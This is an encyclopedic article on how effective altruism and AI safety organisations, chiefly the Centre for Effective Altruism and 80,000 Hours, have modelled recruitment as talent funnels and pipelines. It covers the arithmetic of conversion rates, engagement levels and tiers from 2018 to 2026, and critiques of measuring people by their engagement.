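# Talent funnels and pipelines in effective altruism and AI safety: how the idea developed

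## What a talent funnel is and who built one

A talent funnel is a model of recruitment in which many people hear of an idea, fewer take it up, and a few make it their work. Organisations in effective altruism and AI safety have used the model since the mid-2010s to decide which programmes to run, whom to run them for, and how to tell whether they are working.

### The movement, the field and three organisations

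*Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's main website, describes effective altruism as a research field that looks for the world's most pressing problems and the best ways to tackle them, and a practical movement that acts on the findings. Scholars at Oxford first formalised the idea, and tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. They favour large, neglected problems that more work could help to solve, which has led them to malaria nets, factory farming, pandemics and AI. Some mainly give money, while others use the same criteria to choose a career. A talent funnel is a way of finding more people who will choose their careers this way.

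AI safety is one of the fields these people enter. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, uses the term for any work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, including both policy work and technical research. A central technical problem is alignment, or how to ensure that AI systems keep furthering human values once they equal or surpass people in ability. The field was tiny when the first talent funnels appeared. The guide estimates that a few dozen people worked in it full time in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the number of alignment researchers alone at a few thousand, so these estimates depend a good deal on who is counted.

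The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) maintains the movement's shared infrastructure. It runs conferences, supports hundreds of student and city groups, moderates an online forum and makes grants. CEA's *What is CEA?* also says that it chooses work that addresses "key bottlenecks in the community" suited to its strengths. CEA had 66 core staff at the end of 2025, according to *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a progress report from its chief executive, Zach Robinson.

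80,000 Hours gives free advice to people who want their careers to do good. Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011 and named it after the length of a working life, calculated as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board, and had advised more than 7,500 people one to one by early 2026. Over 3,000 people have told the charity that they changed to a path with more impact because of it. It measures its success mainly by these self-reported changes.

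Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and has supported AI safety since 2015. It is now the largest funder of AI safety work and the main funder of 80,000 Hours. It therefore funds much of the advice that steers people towards the field and many of the employers that might hire them.

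### From selling to recruiting

The funnel model comes from marketing. A business that sells online can count how many people see its advertisement, visit its site and pay. Each count is smaller than the last, so a chart of them narrows like a funnel. The image is about a century old. In a 1924 book on selling bonds, William W. Townsend told salesmen to picture a broad set of facts forced through a funnel until the customer looked favourably on one of them.

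A business uses the chart to decide where to work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explained its own funnel with the example of a company that has a slick payment process but no visitors, and should probably focus on attracting visitors. Each step also has its own audience. An interesting blog may bring strangers to the site, while a person about to pay needs answers to last-minute worries. CEA had to make the same kind of decision about its projects, some of which served newcomers and some of which served people who were already committed. The funnel was one of five simple models it used to do so, and CEA's *Models of Community Building* warns that each model hides important issues.

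CEA noted that customers in a market seldom deal with each other, whereas community members do and influence how far others progress. A newcomer who has picked up a garbled version of the ideas may pass it on, so CEA wanted people at every stage, including the most casual, to understand the ideas accurately.

Another difference turned out to matter more. A shop will sell to anyone who can pay, but the last step of a talent funnel is usually a job. Someone has to offer that job, very often an organisation other than the one that did the recruiting, so a recruit can complete every earlier step and still be rejected by every employer.

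### The arithmetic

A stage is a point in the funnel at which an organisation can count people, such as visiting a website or finishing a course. The conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach the next. Multiplying all the rates together gives the share who get the whole way through, so that:

people out = people in × conversion rate 1 × conversion rate 2 × … × conversion rate *n*

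In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 people hear of a field in one year. Of these, 10% take an introductory course, 20% of course participants go on to a research fellowship, and 25% of the fellows find a job in the field. That makes 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 50 people. The table compares two ways to increase that number.

| Invented case | Hear of the field | Take the course | Enter the fellowship | Find a job |
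|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Twice the intake | 20,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Twice the rate from course to fellowship (40%) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |

Doubling the intake and doubling one conversion rate have the same effect on the final number, because that number is the intake multiplied by each conversion rate. The amount of work differs, however, since doubling the intake means the course has to teach 2,000 people instead of 1,000.

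To decide where to put its effort, an organisation therefore needs to know not only the formula but also what each improvement would cost and how much room for improvement is left, since no rate can exceed 100%. If 90% of the people who reach a company's payment page already pay, a perfect page would raise sales by only a ninth, whereas the number of visitors might grow many times over. This is the reasoning behind CEA's advice to its imaginary company.

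The rates also have to hold steady as the intake grows, and they may not. An advertising campaign that doubles the number of newcomers may well bring in people who are less interested than those who found the field by themselves. Every stage must also have room. If the fellowship has only 200 places, neither change in the table produces any extra jobs. The fellowship is then the bottleneck, the stage or resource that limits the output of the whole funnel. Only more places, or more success among the 200 people who get one, would help.

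80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* (2016) contains one of the earliest sets of figures for a talent funnel. The charity counted visitors to its site, new newsletter subscribers, and "significant plan changes". It recorded a plan change when someone reported a new intended career path, credited 80,000 Hours with the change, and thought it would raise their lifetime impact. Staff then weighted each change at 0.1, 1 or 10, according to how much difference they estimated the charity had made.

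| 80,000 Hours | 2015 | 2016 (January to November) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the site | 513,697 | 834,310 | 62% |
| New newsletter subscribers | 23,271 | 56,173 | 141% |
| Weighted plan changes | 320.2 | 910.9 | 184% |

The product formula splits this growth into three factors. Visitors rose by a factor of 1.62. New subscribers per visitor rose from 4.5% to 6.7%, a factor of 1.49, and weighted plan changes per new subscriber rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, a factor of 1.18. Multiplied together, these give about 2.8, the factor by which weighted plan changes grew. The rise in visitors was the largest of the three, but alone it would have produced growth of 62% rather than the actual 184%.

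These ratios are not true conversion rates, because nobody followed a group of visitors to see what became of them. A person who changed plans in 2016 might have subscribed years earlier or not at all. Workshops and coaching uncovered 29% of that year's weighted total. The figure of 910.9 is a weighted score, not a head count. In 2016, 1,414 people reported a change, most of them with a weight of 0.1 or 1. Only 32 changes across 2015 and 2016 had a weight of 10. Half of those led to jobs at effective altruist organisations, and two led to AI safety research.

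The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) faced the same difficulty nearly a decade later. In *CEA is growing again*, it counted about 58,000 people who at least explored effective altruism through its programmes in 2025, and about 2,700 recent participants who held high-impact roles. The second number is just under 5% of the first, but that is not a newcomer's chance of ending up in such a role, because the two counts come from the same year and CEA measured them differently. Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's growth work, wrote in *Growing requires growth* that conversion tracking was among the gaps still to fill.

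A single step is much easier to measure if one organisation controls both ends of it. When CEA rewrote its welcome emails for new newsletter subscribers, the click rate rose from 10.6% to 17.5%. No organisation controls the whole path from watching a first video to getting a job in AI safety.

### Funnel and pipeline

It helps to distinguish a funnel, which is one organisation's view of its own audience, from a pipeline, which is a chain of programmes that takes a person from first interest to a job. Different organisations often run the programmes in a pipeline.

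*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum (the discussion site that CEA runs), describes such a chain, with different organisations doing the work at each step. People discover AI safety through videos, books, friends or a university group. Some begin to care seriously about it, often after a conference or retreat. They then learn skills in a mentored programme and choose a job, perhaps with help from a careers adviser.

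The two images also imply different attitudes to loss. A shop expects most visitors to leave without buying, but people who drop out of a pipeline count as leaks that somebody ought to fix. Several of the leaks in the post occur where one organisation's work ends and another's should begin. For example, a viewer becomes interested in AI risk, but the video doesn't show where to learn more, or a student finishes a course and the mentor has no good advice on what to do next. The post's author acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Many people in the field agree about some of these leaks, but others are speculation by people who have run or completed programmes.

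A comment under the post describes a real case. A mid-career generalist at a grantmaker outside the movement saw a Coefficient Giving vacancy on LinkedIn and contacted a college classmate who worked there. The classmate encouraged them to apply and sent links to 80,000 Hours and other careers advisers. Coefficient Giving rejected the application with detailed feedback but didn't point to any such advice. The applicant went back to the classmate's links and eventually completed a course at BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online. They thought this would have been very unlikely without the classmate. Neither Coefficient Giving's count of applicants nor BlueDot's count of students would show both the rejection and the later success.

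Everyday usage is looser. EAN, the effective altruism organisation in the Netherlands, calls its programmes a "pipeline" from awareness to sustained engagement and says its introductory course has a "funnel".

### Changes of emphasis, 2015 to 2026

- 2015: At about this time 80,000 Hours began to play down earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) in favour of direct work in research, advocacy and policy, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*.
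- 2016: The charity ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem in the world, a ranking that it has kept ever since.
- 2018–19: In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) judged that a shortage of particular skills held back its priority areas more than a shortage of money did.
- 2021: BlueDot Impact started up, and its courses have since reached more than 7,000 people.
- 2023–24: Engagement with most of CEA's programmes fell moderately after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.
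- Early 2025: CEA made its first concerted effort since that collapse to enlarge the movement, and by the end of the year the number of people at each stage of its funnel had grown by 20–25%.
- Early 2025: With 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the charity turned its new work towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can), planned more headhunting, and cut back on general community building.
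- August 2025: Chris Clay complained in *AI safety’s talent pipeline is over-optimised* that the programmes were built around future researchers and served other recruits badly.
- 2026: *AI safety fieldbuilding* urged more people to run talent programmes instead of doing research, because so few qualified candidates applied for those jobs.
- 2026: *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reported that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships within the year, although many of the fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants.

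## The Centre for Effective Altruism's circles and funnel

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published its funnel in April 2018, with names for the people at each level. It put no dates on its models, and an online bibliography wrongly dates its overview of them to 2019. CEA had already announced the circles, the funnel and the overview in *CEA update, May 2018* (2018), an email of 1 May, and the EA Newsletter (2018) mentioned them on 10 May. A related model, which splits a person's impact into three factors, is slightly older. On 1 April, CEA described it as just published in *CEA update, April 2018* (2018). Two earlier models of how ideas spread, from 2015 and 2017, help to explain why CEA put so little effort into the top of its funnel.

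### Six levels of engagement

In *The Concentric Circles model*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) sorted people by engagement, which it treated as a combination of three things. People engage with the ideas when they know the movement's research, think well of it and understand the mindset behind it. They show dedication when they devote more of their resources to acting on those ideas. They engage with the community when they read its online content, comment on the EA Forum, go to events or run related projects. CEA expected the three to usually go together. It thought a precise definition was impossible, so the levels are rough descriptions, and two staff members might well place the same person at different levels.

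| Level | Understanding | Readiness to act | Typical time and activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | None yet | Might be sympathetic | None yet |
| Followers | Some of the core ideas | Find the ideas plausible but don't act on them | A couple of hours: the newsletter, some reading, one or two local events |
| Participants | The core ideas, well | Motivated to act | A couple of days, or a commitment such as a trial giving pledge |
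| Contributors | The core ideas in detail, and some of the more advanced ones | Willing to make significant sacrifices | Weeks or months: a full giving pledge, an internship, running a local group |
| Core | Most of the ideas, usually with expertise in some | Have devoted most of their resources | A career: a job at an organisation that shares the movement's aims, or earning to give |
| Leadership | As for the core | As for the core | Leading a major organisation or the movement's intellectual development |

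The audience includes only the members of the public who might like the ideas if they came across them. From there, the time involved grows from hours to days to months. For the core, CEA looked at careers instead of time. Core members have also already made the large sacrifices that contributors are willing to make. A person usually can't move from contributor to core member alone, because the move tends to require a job offer or a grant.

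CEA used the circles mainly for internal planning. For example, when staff discussed whom to invite to EA Global, the movement's main conference, they could ask whether it was for contributors only or for participants too. CEA admitted that the circles simplify the real community. People who work on AI safety, biosecurity and animal welfare form distinct but overlapping communities, so someone could be central to one and barely known in another.

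The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) used Bill Gates as an example to show that its circles did not measure impact. CEA thought Gates had probably had more impact than nearly everyone in the community, and he had read and endorsed some of the movement's research. But he had taken little part in the community in person and was not highly engaged overall, so CEA placed him outside the core.

### From description to plan

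The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) called the circles descriptive and the funnel prescriptive. The circles name the levels of engagement, and the funnel is a plan for moving people towards the centre. In its overview, CEA suggested picturing the circles as the funnel seen from above, with the outermost circle as the wide mouth.

If the circles are only labels, they just have to be convenient, but a plan to move people inwards makes sense only if people do more good as they become more engaged. CEA expected this to be true on average. Critics doubted it. *Community vs network* (Nash, 2019), for example, questioned where most of the movement's impact occurs.

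The Centre for Effective Altruism assigned projects to each step of the funnel:

- **Audience to followers:** People who had only just heard of effective altruism were not a focus for CEA in 2018. It did support two things they were likely to come across once they showed an interest, the EA Newsletter and local groups.
- **Followers to participants:** Local groups appear again here, along with written content and EAGx conferences, which local organisers run with CEA's support. So does Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their income to effective charities.
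- **Participants to contributors:** CEA relied on EA Global and on internships in its own office.
- **Contributors to core:** CEA offered grants for people's projects, small events and individual coaching.
- **Core to leadership:** CEA expected new leaders to emerge as people founded organisations and opened up areas of research. It ran a Leaders' Forum but did not try to influence how many leaders there were or who they were.

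People further down the funnel each receive more attention. Sending a newsletter to one more reader costs almost nothing, but a coach can see only a limited number of people.

### Why CEA worked on the step into the core

In 2018 CEA concentrated on moving contributors into the core. It believed that many contributors were willing and able to work full time on pressing problems but needed help gaining the skills and contacts. In *CEA update, February 2018*, it said that the community's most prominent bottleneck was a lack of talented people doing direct work, a view 80,000 Hours shared. It also argued that a few people could have far more impact than the rest and deserved more of CEA's time.

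CEA therefore set up an Individual Outreach Team to get to know the most engaged members through conversations and small monthly events. It compared these members to a start-up's "top 100 users", a phrase it associated with Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator whose programme CEA had completed in 2017.

The product formula for a funnel shows why starting near the bottom is attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the people at each level move on to the next. A new follower is three steps from the core, so CEA would need 1,000 new followers to gain one core member (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but only ten new contributors, who are one step away. Even if helping a contributor cost fifty times as much as attracting a follower, working with contributors would be cheaper. The reasoning fails if the supply of contributors runs out, or if there are no jobs for them to move into.

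CEA had no such numbers of its own and published the funnel without conversion rates. Getting better data was another of its priorities for 2018. It had been testing a measure of changes in people's plans, but the implementation had bugs and staff were working on a new version. CEA therefore chose its priority based on what staff knew about the community. That knowledge may have been a good guide when the community was small, but outsiders could not check it.

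The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also had trouble running the projects for this step. CEA reported that EA Grants had funded 21 projects in 2017. By April 2018 it was taking applications only by referral, because it had overestimated how many projects one team could run at once. It was looking for a part-time evaluator to help.

CEA's view of when advanced AI might arrive supported the same patient approach. *CEA's 2018 strategy* (2018) argued that if artificial general intelligence was less than ten years away, the most useful resources would be highly talented AI researchers, strategists and policymakers, and connections with key players. With more time, it would be more valuable to build a community whose members could move to whatever problem turned out to matter most. CEA thought the shorter timeline was unlikely, and also that it was better placed to work on the longer one.

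### A community is not a shop

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said that fostering a community required a more cooperative approach than some businesses take. Members also influence one another, so the conversion rates depend on who is already in the funnel. A well-informed contributor who runs a local group may raise the rate at which followers become participants, while a careless one may lower it. CEA listed "dilution" among the main risks to the movement, meaning that a simplified version of the ideas, or a group of people less committed to them, might come to dominate.

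CEA also argued that a closely connected group could achieve much more than the same number of people acting alone. It described the community's total impact as a product of money, talent, ideas and coordination, so that more of one makes the others more valuable. It relied mainly on the standard economic case for specialisation and on its own observation that people deeply immersed in the community, often in hubs such as Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, ran disproportionately valuable projects. CEA conceded that bias might have influenced this observation, and its staff belonged to the same circles as the people they were judging.

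Student groups took up the funnel within months. In August 2018, O'Keefe (2018) proposed in *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision* that his university group judge its activities by whether they moved people further down the funnel. He wanted to replace general introductory events with something closer to a taster, follow up with one-to-one conversations, and then hold social events to make committed members feel at home. He also wanted to give less attention to donation pledges. He defined a core member as someone who gives the movement's considerations at least 80% of the weight in choosing a career, a far narrower definition than CEA's. He admitted he had no solid model of how people make the final step.

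Holly Elmore, who commented on a draft, was torn. She thought spreading the word around Harvard might raise the movement's prestige among influential people and lead many others to give more. O'Keefe's plan seemed to her to turn effective altruism into "a secret society". O'Keefe largely agreed that wider outreach had value, but thought developing core members was more valuable.

### Impact as a product of three factors

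Engagement alone cannot explain how Gates could have so much impact from outside the core. The three-factor model can. In its 2018 strategy, the Centre for Effective Altruism described the good that a person can be expected to do as a product in the mathematical sense:

impact = resources × dedication × realization

Resources are what a person has to offer, including money and useful labour. CEA also counted skills and networks. Dedication is the proportion of those resources the person devotes to helping, and realization is how efficiently the person uses that share.

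Two of the three factors, dedication and realization, are related to engagement. Dedication is a component of engagement, and CEA thought that people who knew the ideas and the community probably had higher realization. The circles don't represent the third factor, resources, though CEA believed resources varied the most from person to person, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

The following example uses invented numbers. It measures realization as a percentage of the good that the best use of the same money would do, which simplifies CEA's definition.

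| Invented case | Resources per year | Dedication | Realization | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | $100,000 | 80% | 90% | $72,000 |
| Less engaged donor | $10 million | 5% | 30% | $150,000 |

The donor gives away a small share of a fortune and chooses charities rather badly, but still does about twice as much good as the core member. The core member can't catch up by becoming more engaged, because even perfect dedication and realization would raise their impact by only $28,000, to $100,000. The donor would add $30,000 just by raising their dedication from 5% to 6%.

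CEA had reason to teach and coach people rather than spend its time on millionaires, because it thought that dedication and realization might be easier to influence than resources. The enormous variation in resources was still a reason to be selective about whom to teach and coach. CEA accepted both arguments, and acknowledged that being selective was in tension with its wish for a diverse and welcoming community.

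If all three factors are positive, the formula also can't represent people who make things worse, because the product is always positive. CEA's list of risks includes such people, who cause direct harm through badly judged projects or occupy a space that somebody better could have filled. Realization would have to be negative for them, and more resources or dedication would then increase the harm.

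### Why CEA moved away from mass outreach

CEA's reluctance to advertise, unusual for an organisation with a funnel, goes back to a model from May 2015, which Cotton-Barratt (2015) used in *How valuable is movement growth?* to compare recruiting supporters with doing direct work. The model tracks each person's awareness of the movement and their inclination towards it, which is how they feel about its ideas or would feel if they knew them.

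Publicity that raises awareness without improving inclination can bring in recruits immediately but still do harm, because it may put off others who would have joined later. This loss is greater the larger the movement could eventually become. Cotton-Barratt thought the movement could have millions of members within twenty to fifty years, and so recommended giving inclination more weight than awareness in many trade-offs.

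Two years later, *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) ranked ways of communicating by how much nuance they preserve. The ranking depends on how many ideas can be covered, how deeply each can be explored, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust to feedback. A long conversation does well on all four, while a political quarrel on Twitter does badly. Vaughan's main example of lost nuance was earning to give. Philosophers had discussed it at length in a journal article and a thesis, but after interviews in the mass media it appeared under headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

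CEA gave up its earlier emphasis on the mass media and turned to books, podcasts, conferences and local groups. By 2018 it aimed more specifically to inform people who were already likely to be sympathetic, whom it called the "audience", because inclination seemed harder to change than awareness.

The evidence for the policy was thin. Misleading headlines show that journalists had simplified an idea, but not how many readers lost interest in effective altruism as a result, or how many first heard of it that way and later joined. CEA also wrote in February 2018 that the movement would need many more people, but that it wanted to build the capacity to absorb them first.

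### Counting people in 2025 and 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) returned to growth in 2025. *Stewardship* (Robinson and Howie, 2025), by CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, committed the organisation to a more active role, in which it would help steer the community as well as supply it with services, without claiming to own it. To measure progress, staff built a new model with tiers of engagement. They set no 2025 targets for the first tier, because CEA had very little marketing capacity at the start of the year, or for the sixth, because they wanted to develop their measure of the fifth first.

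The table gives the figures that the Centre for Effective Altruism published in February 2026, with growth calculated from its rounded counts.

| Tier | Examples of what qualifies | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Viewing three pages of the main website, clicking a newsletter link | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
| Actively involved | Attending an EAGx conference, finishing an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
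| Committing to impact | Attending EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
| Actualizing impact | Holding a high-impact job, after using a CEA programme in the previous three years | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |

CEA comfortably exceeded the targets of 7.5–10%. Its overall like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%, although costs for the exploring tier rose by between 24% and 59%.

These tiers resemble the circles of 2018, but CEA now sorts people by what they do in a given year. Someone who goes to EA Global one year and only reads the newsletter the next drops two tiers. Actions are much easier to count than understanding or sacrifice, but CEA learns less from them. In 2018 a contributor had spent weeks or months on effective altruism and was willing to give up a good deal for it. Now a person can reach the "committing" tier by spending a weekend at EA Global, though the conference selects its attendees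 and CEA says it did not lower its admission standards in 2025.

Growth was uneven within the tiers. The number of website visitors who viewed at least three pages rose from 31,000 to 40,208, and attendance at EA Global rose from 2,294 to 2,943. The number of people who read at least 20 posts on the EA Forum and also wrote something there fell slightly, from 1,809 to 1,798. Among student groups in a pilot programme, the number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84, an increase of 133%. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit* incorrectly gives the increase as 233%.

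The "actualizing" tier differs most from the old core because CEA identifies its members by their jobs, using public LinkedIn data. No amount of giving qualifies a donor, whereas the 2018 core could include people who earned to give. Someone in Gates's position would still be left out, because CEA counts only people who have had recent contact with one of its programmes.

That condition also affects the growth figure. About 30% of the 450-person increase, or roughly 135 people, were professionals who already held high-impact jobs when they first engaged with CEA, so the funnel had not moved them into new jobs. Most of the others had used CEA's programmes before they found their jobs. CEA doesn't claim to have caused all these moves, and it thinks they mostly reflect its work in 2023 and 2024.

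CEA now gives the top of the funnel more attention than it did in 2018. It redesigned the movement's website, ran a campaign of short profiles of people in effective altruism, and held its largest event ever online. The share of website visitors who signed up for the newsletter rose from 0.6% to 2.6%. Earlier worries about dilution still limit how CEA grows. Staff have promised not to water down the ideas or overload mentors to attract more people, and they held back programmes they thought were not ready to expand.

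The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) set a lower goal of 10–15% growth in each tier for 2026 so that it could prepare for a larger expansion from 2027, with the emphasis on the later stages of the funnel. By November 2026, the newsletter had over 60,000 subscribers, according to CEA. EA Global in London drew more than 2,000 people in May, and by November CEA had counted over 9,500 attendances at 27 conferences and summits since January, with some people counted more than once.

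## Objections to measuring people by their engagement

In *A model of an EA group*, Charlie Rogers-Smith applied the funnel to local groups, particularly student groups. CEA had published the piece by August 2018, when O'Keefe listed it alongside CEA's own funnel as a foundational text for the Harvard group.

### The student group as a funnel

Rogers-Smith looked at a group in terms of its "inputs, processes, outputs and measures". Newcomers enter at the top, some leave at every stage, and those who reach the bottom are deeply engaged and have high-impact careers. Rogers-Smith called the stages somewhat arbitrary, but gave organisers things to do and count at each one.

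| Stage | What organisers should do | What they might count |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing people | Recruit at the freshers' fair, give introductory talks, meet interested people for coffee | People at introductory events, people met one to one |
| Developing motivation and knowledge | Give out books, run discussion groups, career workshops and regular socials | Books given out, workshop attendance, how welcome newcomers feel on a scale of 1 to 10 |
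| Deep engagement | Help committed members plan their careers, encourage them to attend EA Global | Regular readers of the EA Forum, members with a career plan, EA Global attendees, giving pledges |
| Long-term engagement | Help members into high-impact careers or into running a group elsewhere | Detailed plans for a high-impact career, members who join or start another group when they leave |

These counts are early signs. A group could measure its main result by counting the members who have, or intend to have, a career in one of 80,000 Hours' "priority paths". Rogers-Smith chose this measure because such careers require dedication and a good understanding of how to improve the world, and because it is simple to use. The guide warns that chasing the early signs can make them useless. For example, an organiser can give out more books by handing them to people who don't want them.

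Organisers also had to choose which stages to focus on. An organiser might help a committed member write a detailed career plan in the time it takes to convince one person that effective altruism might be reasonable. Rogers-Smith thought it more important to get a few people all the way through than to move everyone along by one stage, though a new group might need to do the opposite. The guide says that focusing on the people with the most potential conflicts somewhat with building an inclusive community, and calls this a large limitation.

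Attendance can also mislead an organiser about who has potential. In *My (working) Model of EA Attrition*, an organiser at Queen's University in Canada described students who agreed with the ideas but were too busy acting on them to attend meetings. The organiser thought these were the people the group should reach. The group attracted 40 members in one semester and had about 17 active ones. An organiser can't tell from such figures whether an inactive member has lost interest or is too busy doing good.

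### A wide network or a small core

Nash had met older people of this kind through his work for the London group. Some had ten or twenty years' experience and had never been to an event or read the EA Forum, but had moved to higher-impact organisations or introduced useful people to one another. He called them "the network", as opposed to "the community", and guessed that they made up about 90% of people interested in effective altruism.

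Nash's argument is partly arithmetic. Suppose that, of 100 interested people, 90 are in the network and 10 are in the community, and that each person in the network does one unit of good. If each community member does three times as much, the highest multiple Nash considered, the community produces 30 units and the network produces 90. The community would match the network only if each of its members did nine times as much good as a person in the network.

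Commenters thought the true multiple could be far higher, though nobody had data to settle the question. One expected at least ten, which would put the community ahead by 100 units to 90. Another pointed out that people in the movement regularly talk of individuals with 100 or 1,000 times the impact of others. Nash replied that the network has such people too, and that if they are equally common in both groups, most of them are in the network. The commenter answered that even a small difference in how common they are would change the comparison, and that much might depend on which group Dustin Moskovitz belonged to.

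They also meant different things by "community" and "network". Nash put the community at 500 to 2,000 people. The commenter who expected a multiple of ten put it at about 13,000 by assuming, from a 2018 survey, that the 4,400 people who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge were a third of the total. This commenter thought of the network as people who had perhaps had an hour's conversation about effective altruism. Nash's network included people who had read about it for more than five years, and the commenter agreed that they were much more like the community.

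Even with an accurate total, CEA would not know where to spend its next hour, because the network may do a great deal of good that CEA has little power to increase. The same commenter doubted that organisers could influence the network as much as they influence the community. But Nash's proposal needed fairly few resources. He wanted more groups based on a profession or cause and fewer based on a city, so that a lawyer or consultant could gain one to three useful contacts without joining a close-knit community. *Ideas from network science about EA community building* makes a similar case for weak ties. A professional group can keep graduates in touch after they leave a student group, and contacts outside the movement can tell its members about opportunities they would otherwise miss.

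The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had already conceded that engagement is not the same as impact, using Bill Gates as an example. The part of Nash's objection that still holds is that CEA's 2018 funnel included no project for people who would do a lot of good while staying on the outside.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has since moved partly towards his view. It plans to focus its more ambitious targets from 2027 on the number of people who make significant contributions, because growth earlier in the funnel represents only potential impact. When a reader asked in 2026 whether CEA had considered assessing its effect on careers and donations, a new staff member replied that this was a top priority.

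### Starting from the individual

Nash accepted that people could be more or less involved and asked where the impact was. In 2021 Agarwalla and Khandelwal questioned the scale of involvement itself. They argued that the funnel defines people largely by what they contribute to the movement and implies a single straight route to the centre. Besides Nash's network, they thought the funnel neglected people who leave and the "middle", active members who may never reach the core but benefit from the community and help it in less typical ways.

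They proposed five stages based on a person's own relationship with effective altruism: discovery, learning, exploration and engagement, a major life change, and commitment that lasts more than five years. The stages came from about 22 interviews in 2019 with people who were changing careers or seriously considering it, followed up in February 2020. Three of the people they describe show why the funnel fits badly:

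- Daniel came across 80,000 Hours in 2013 or 2014, did his own research on automation, and trained as a nurse practitioner so that he could give away half his income. He had little to do with the community.
- Carla was a technical AI researcher but found that the work didn't suit her. She felt guilty about giving up a recommended career, then turned to mental health and planned to work as a therapist.
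- Edward first heard of the ideas between 2007 and 2011 and gave money for years "on autopilot". He became seriously involved only in 2018, when applying to EA Global prompted him to read more and visit a local group.

CEA's circles have no obvious place for Daniel, who was prepared to make a core member's sacrifices but had about as much contact with the community as a follower. CEA had allowed for such cases by noting that dedication, knowledge and contact do not always go together. Carla is a harder case for the funnel, because leaving AI research looks like a step backwards if the aim is to fill priority jobs. But it may have been the right decision, since she was unlikely to do that job well.

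The interviews show that routes vary, but not how often. They also provide little evidence about two of the neglected groups, the outer network and those who have left, since people in the middle of a career change are unlikely to be typical of either. Agarwalla and Khandelwal acknowledge that their alternative doesn't account for how much more some people can contribute than others, is harder to track, and doesn't show an organiser whom to help first. They recommend the funnel for narrower tasks such as hiring or finding volunteers.

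Their criticism that the funnel is inward-looking is only partly fair. CEA's core includes people who earn to give, who may donate only to causes outside the movement. But these donors must also stay engaged with the community's ideas, so someone who loses touch no longer qualifies, even if they give just as much.

The complaint about straight routes is weaker now that CEA's newer tiers let people move down as well as up from year to year. The complaint about leavers still stands, because the published totals don't show how many people left. The "committing" tier grew by about 1,000 people in 2025, which could mean 1,000 arrivals and no departures, or 3,000 arrivals and 2,000 departures. A community that keeps its members could therefore have the same totals as one that replaces most of them every year.

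### Sending people on to other fields

People also leave because they have found what they came for. Nash's 2019 post contained a second proposal, published separately in 2022 as *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation*. He suggested that newcomers should use the movement to work out their values, choose a problem and meet people who work on it, and then join that field. The movement would go back to helping undecided people and looking for new causes.

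One reason is that the usual route into a field can be long. A person might have to accept effective altruism, then longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key priority), then the importance of existential risks, before arriving at biosecurity. If, for illustration, half of the people accept each of the three later steps, only one in eight of those who accept effective altruism reaches biosecurity. Somebody who already worries about pandemics could go straight to biosecurity without accepting any of the earlier ideas.

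For this to work, each field needs its own equivalent of CEA. Nash thought that most organisations devoted to a single cause put research first and lobbying or communications second, so that community building came third or fourth and often didn't get done. He listed what he knew of in 2022:

| Field | Advice on giving | Careers advice | Events and coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global development | GiveWell, The Life You Can Save | Probably Good | None he could think of |
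| AI alignment | A yearly review by one writer | AI Safety Support, 80,000 Hours | Some small conferences |
| Animal welfare | Animal Charity Evaluators | Animal Advocacy Careers | A new project |
| Biosecurity | None he could think of | None he could think of | Informal networks, a new hub in Boston |

The main argument against the plan is that people would settle on a cause too early. One commenter on the 2019 post said they would have joined a group for global poverty or climate change two years earlier, made friends there, and probably heard fewer good arguments for working on anything else. Changing causes would then have meant losing those friends. Nash replied that cause groups should make sure their members understand effective altruism first. He thought the greater risk was losing people at the start because nobody would discuss the problem they cared about.

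This objection is the easiest to reconcile with CEA's position. CEA's account of its circles already allowed for distinct communities around each cause, and its university team later helped launch a separate organisation for AI safety student groups. AI safety has since built its own courses and fellowships. Zach Robinson also insisted in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that effective altruism is bigger than any single cause, which is compatible with the fields running their own affairs.

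CEA's "actualizing" tier counts only people who have used a CEA programme recently. A student who attends EA Global, becomes a biosecurity researcher and never needs CEA again will therefore eventually drop out of the count, even though the student has turned out exactly as Nash wanted.

### From malaria nets to AI risk

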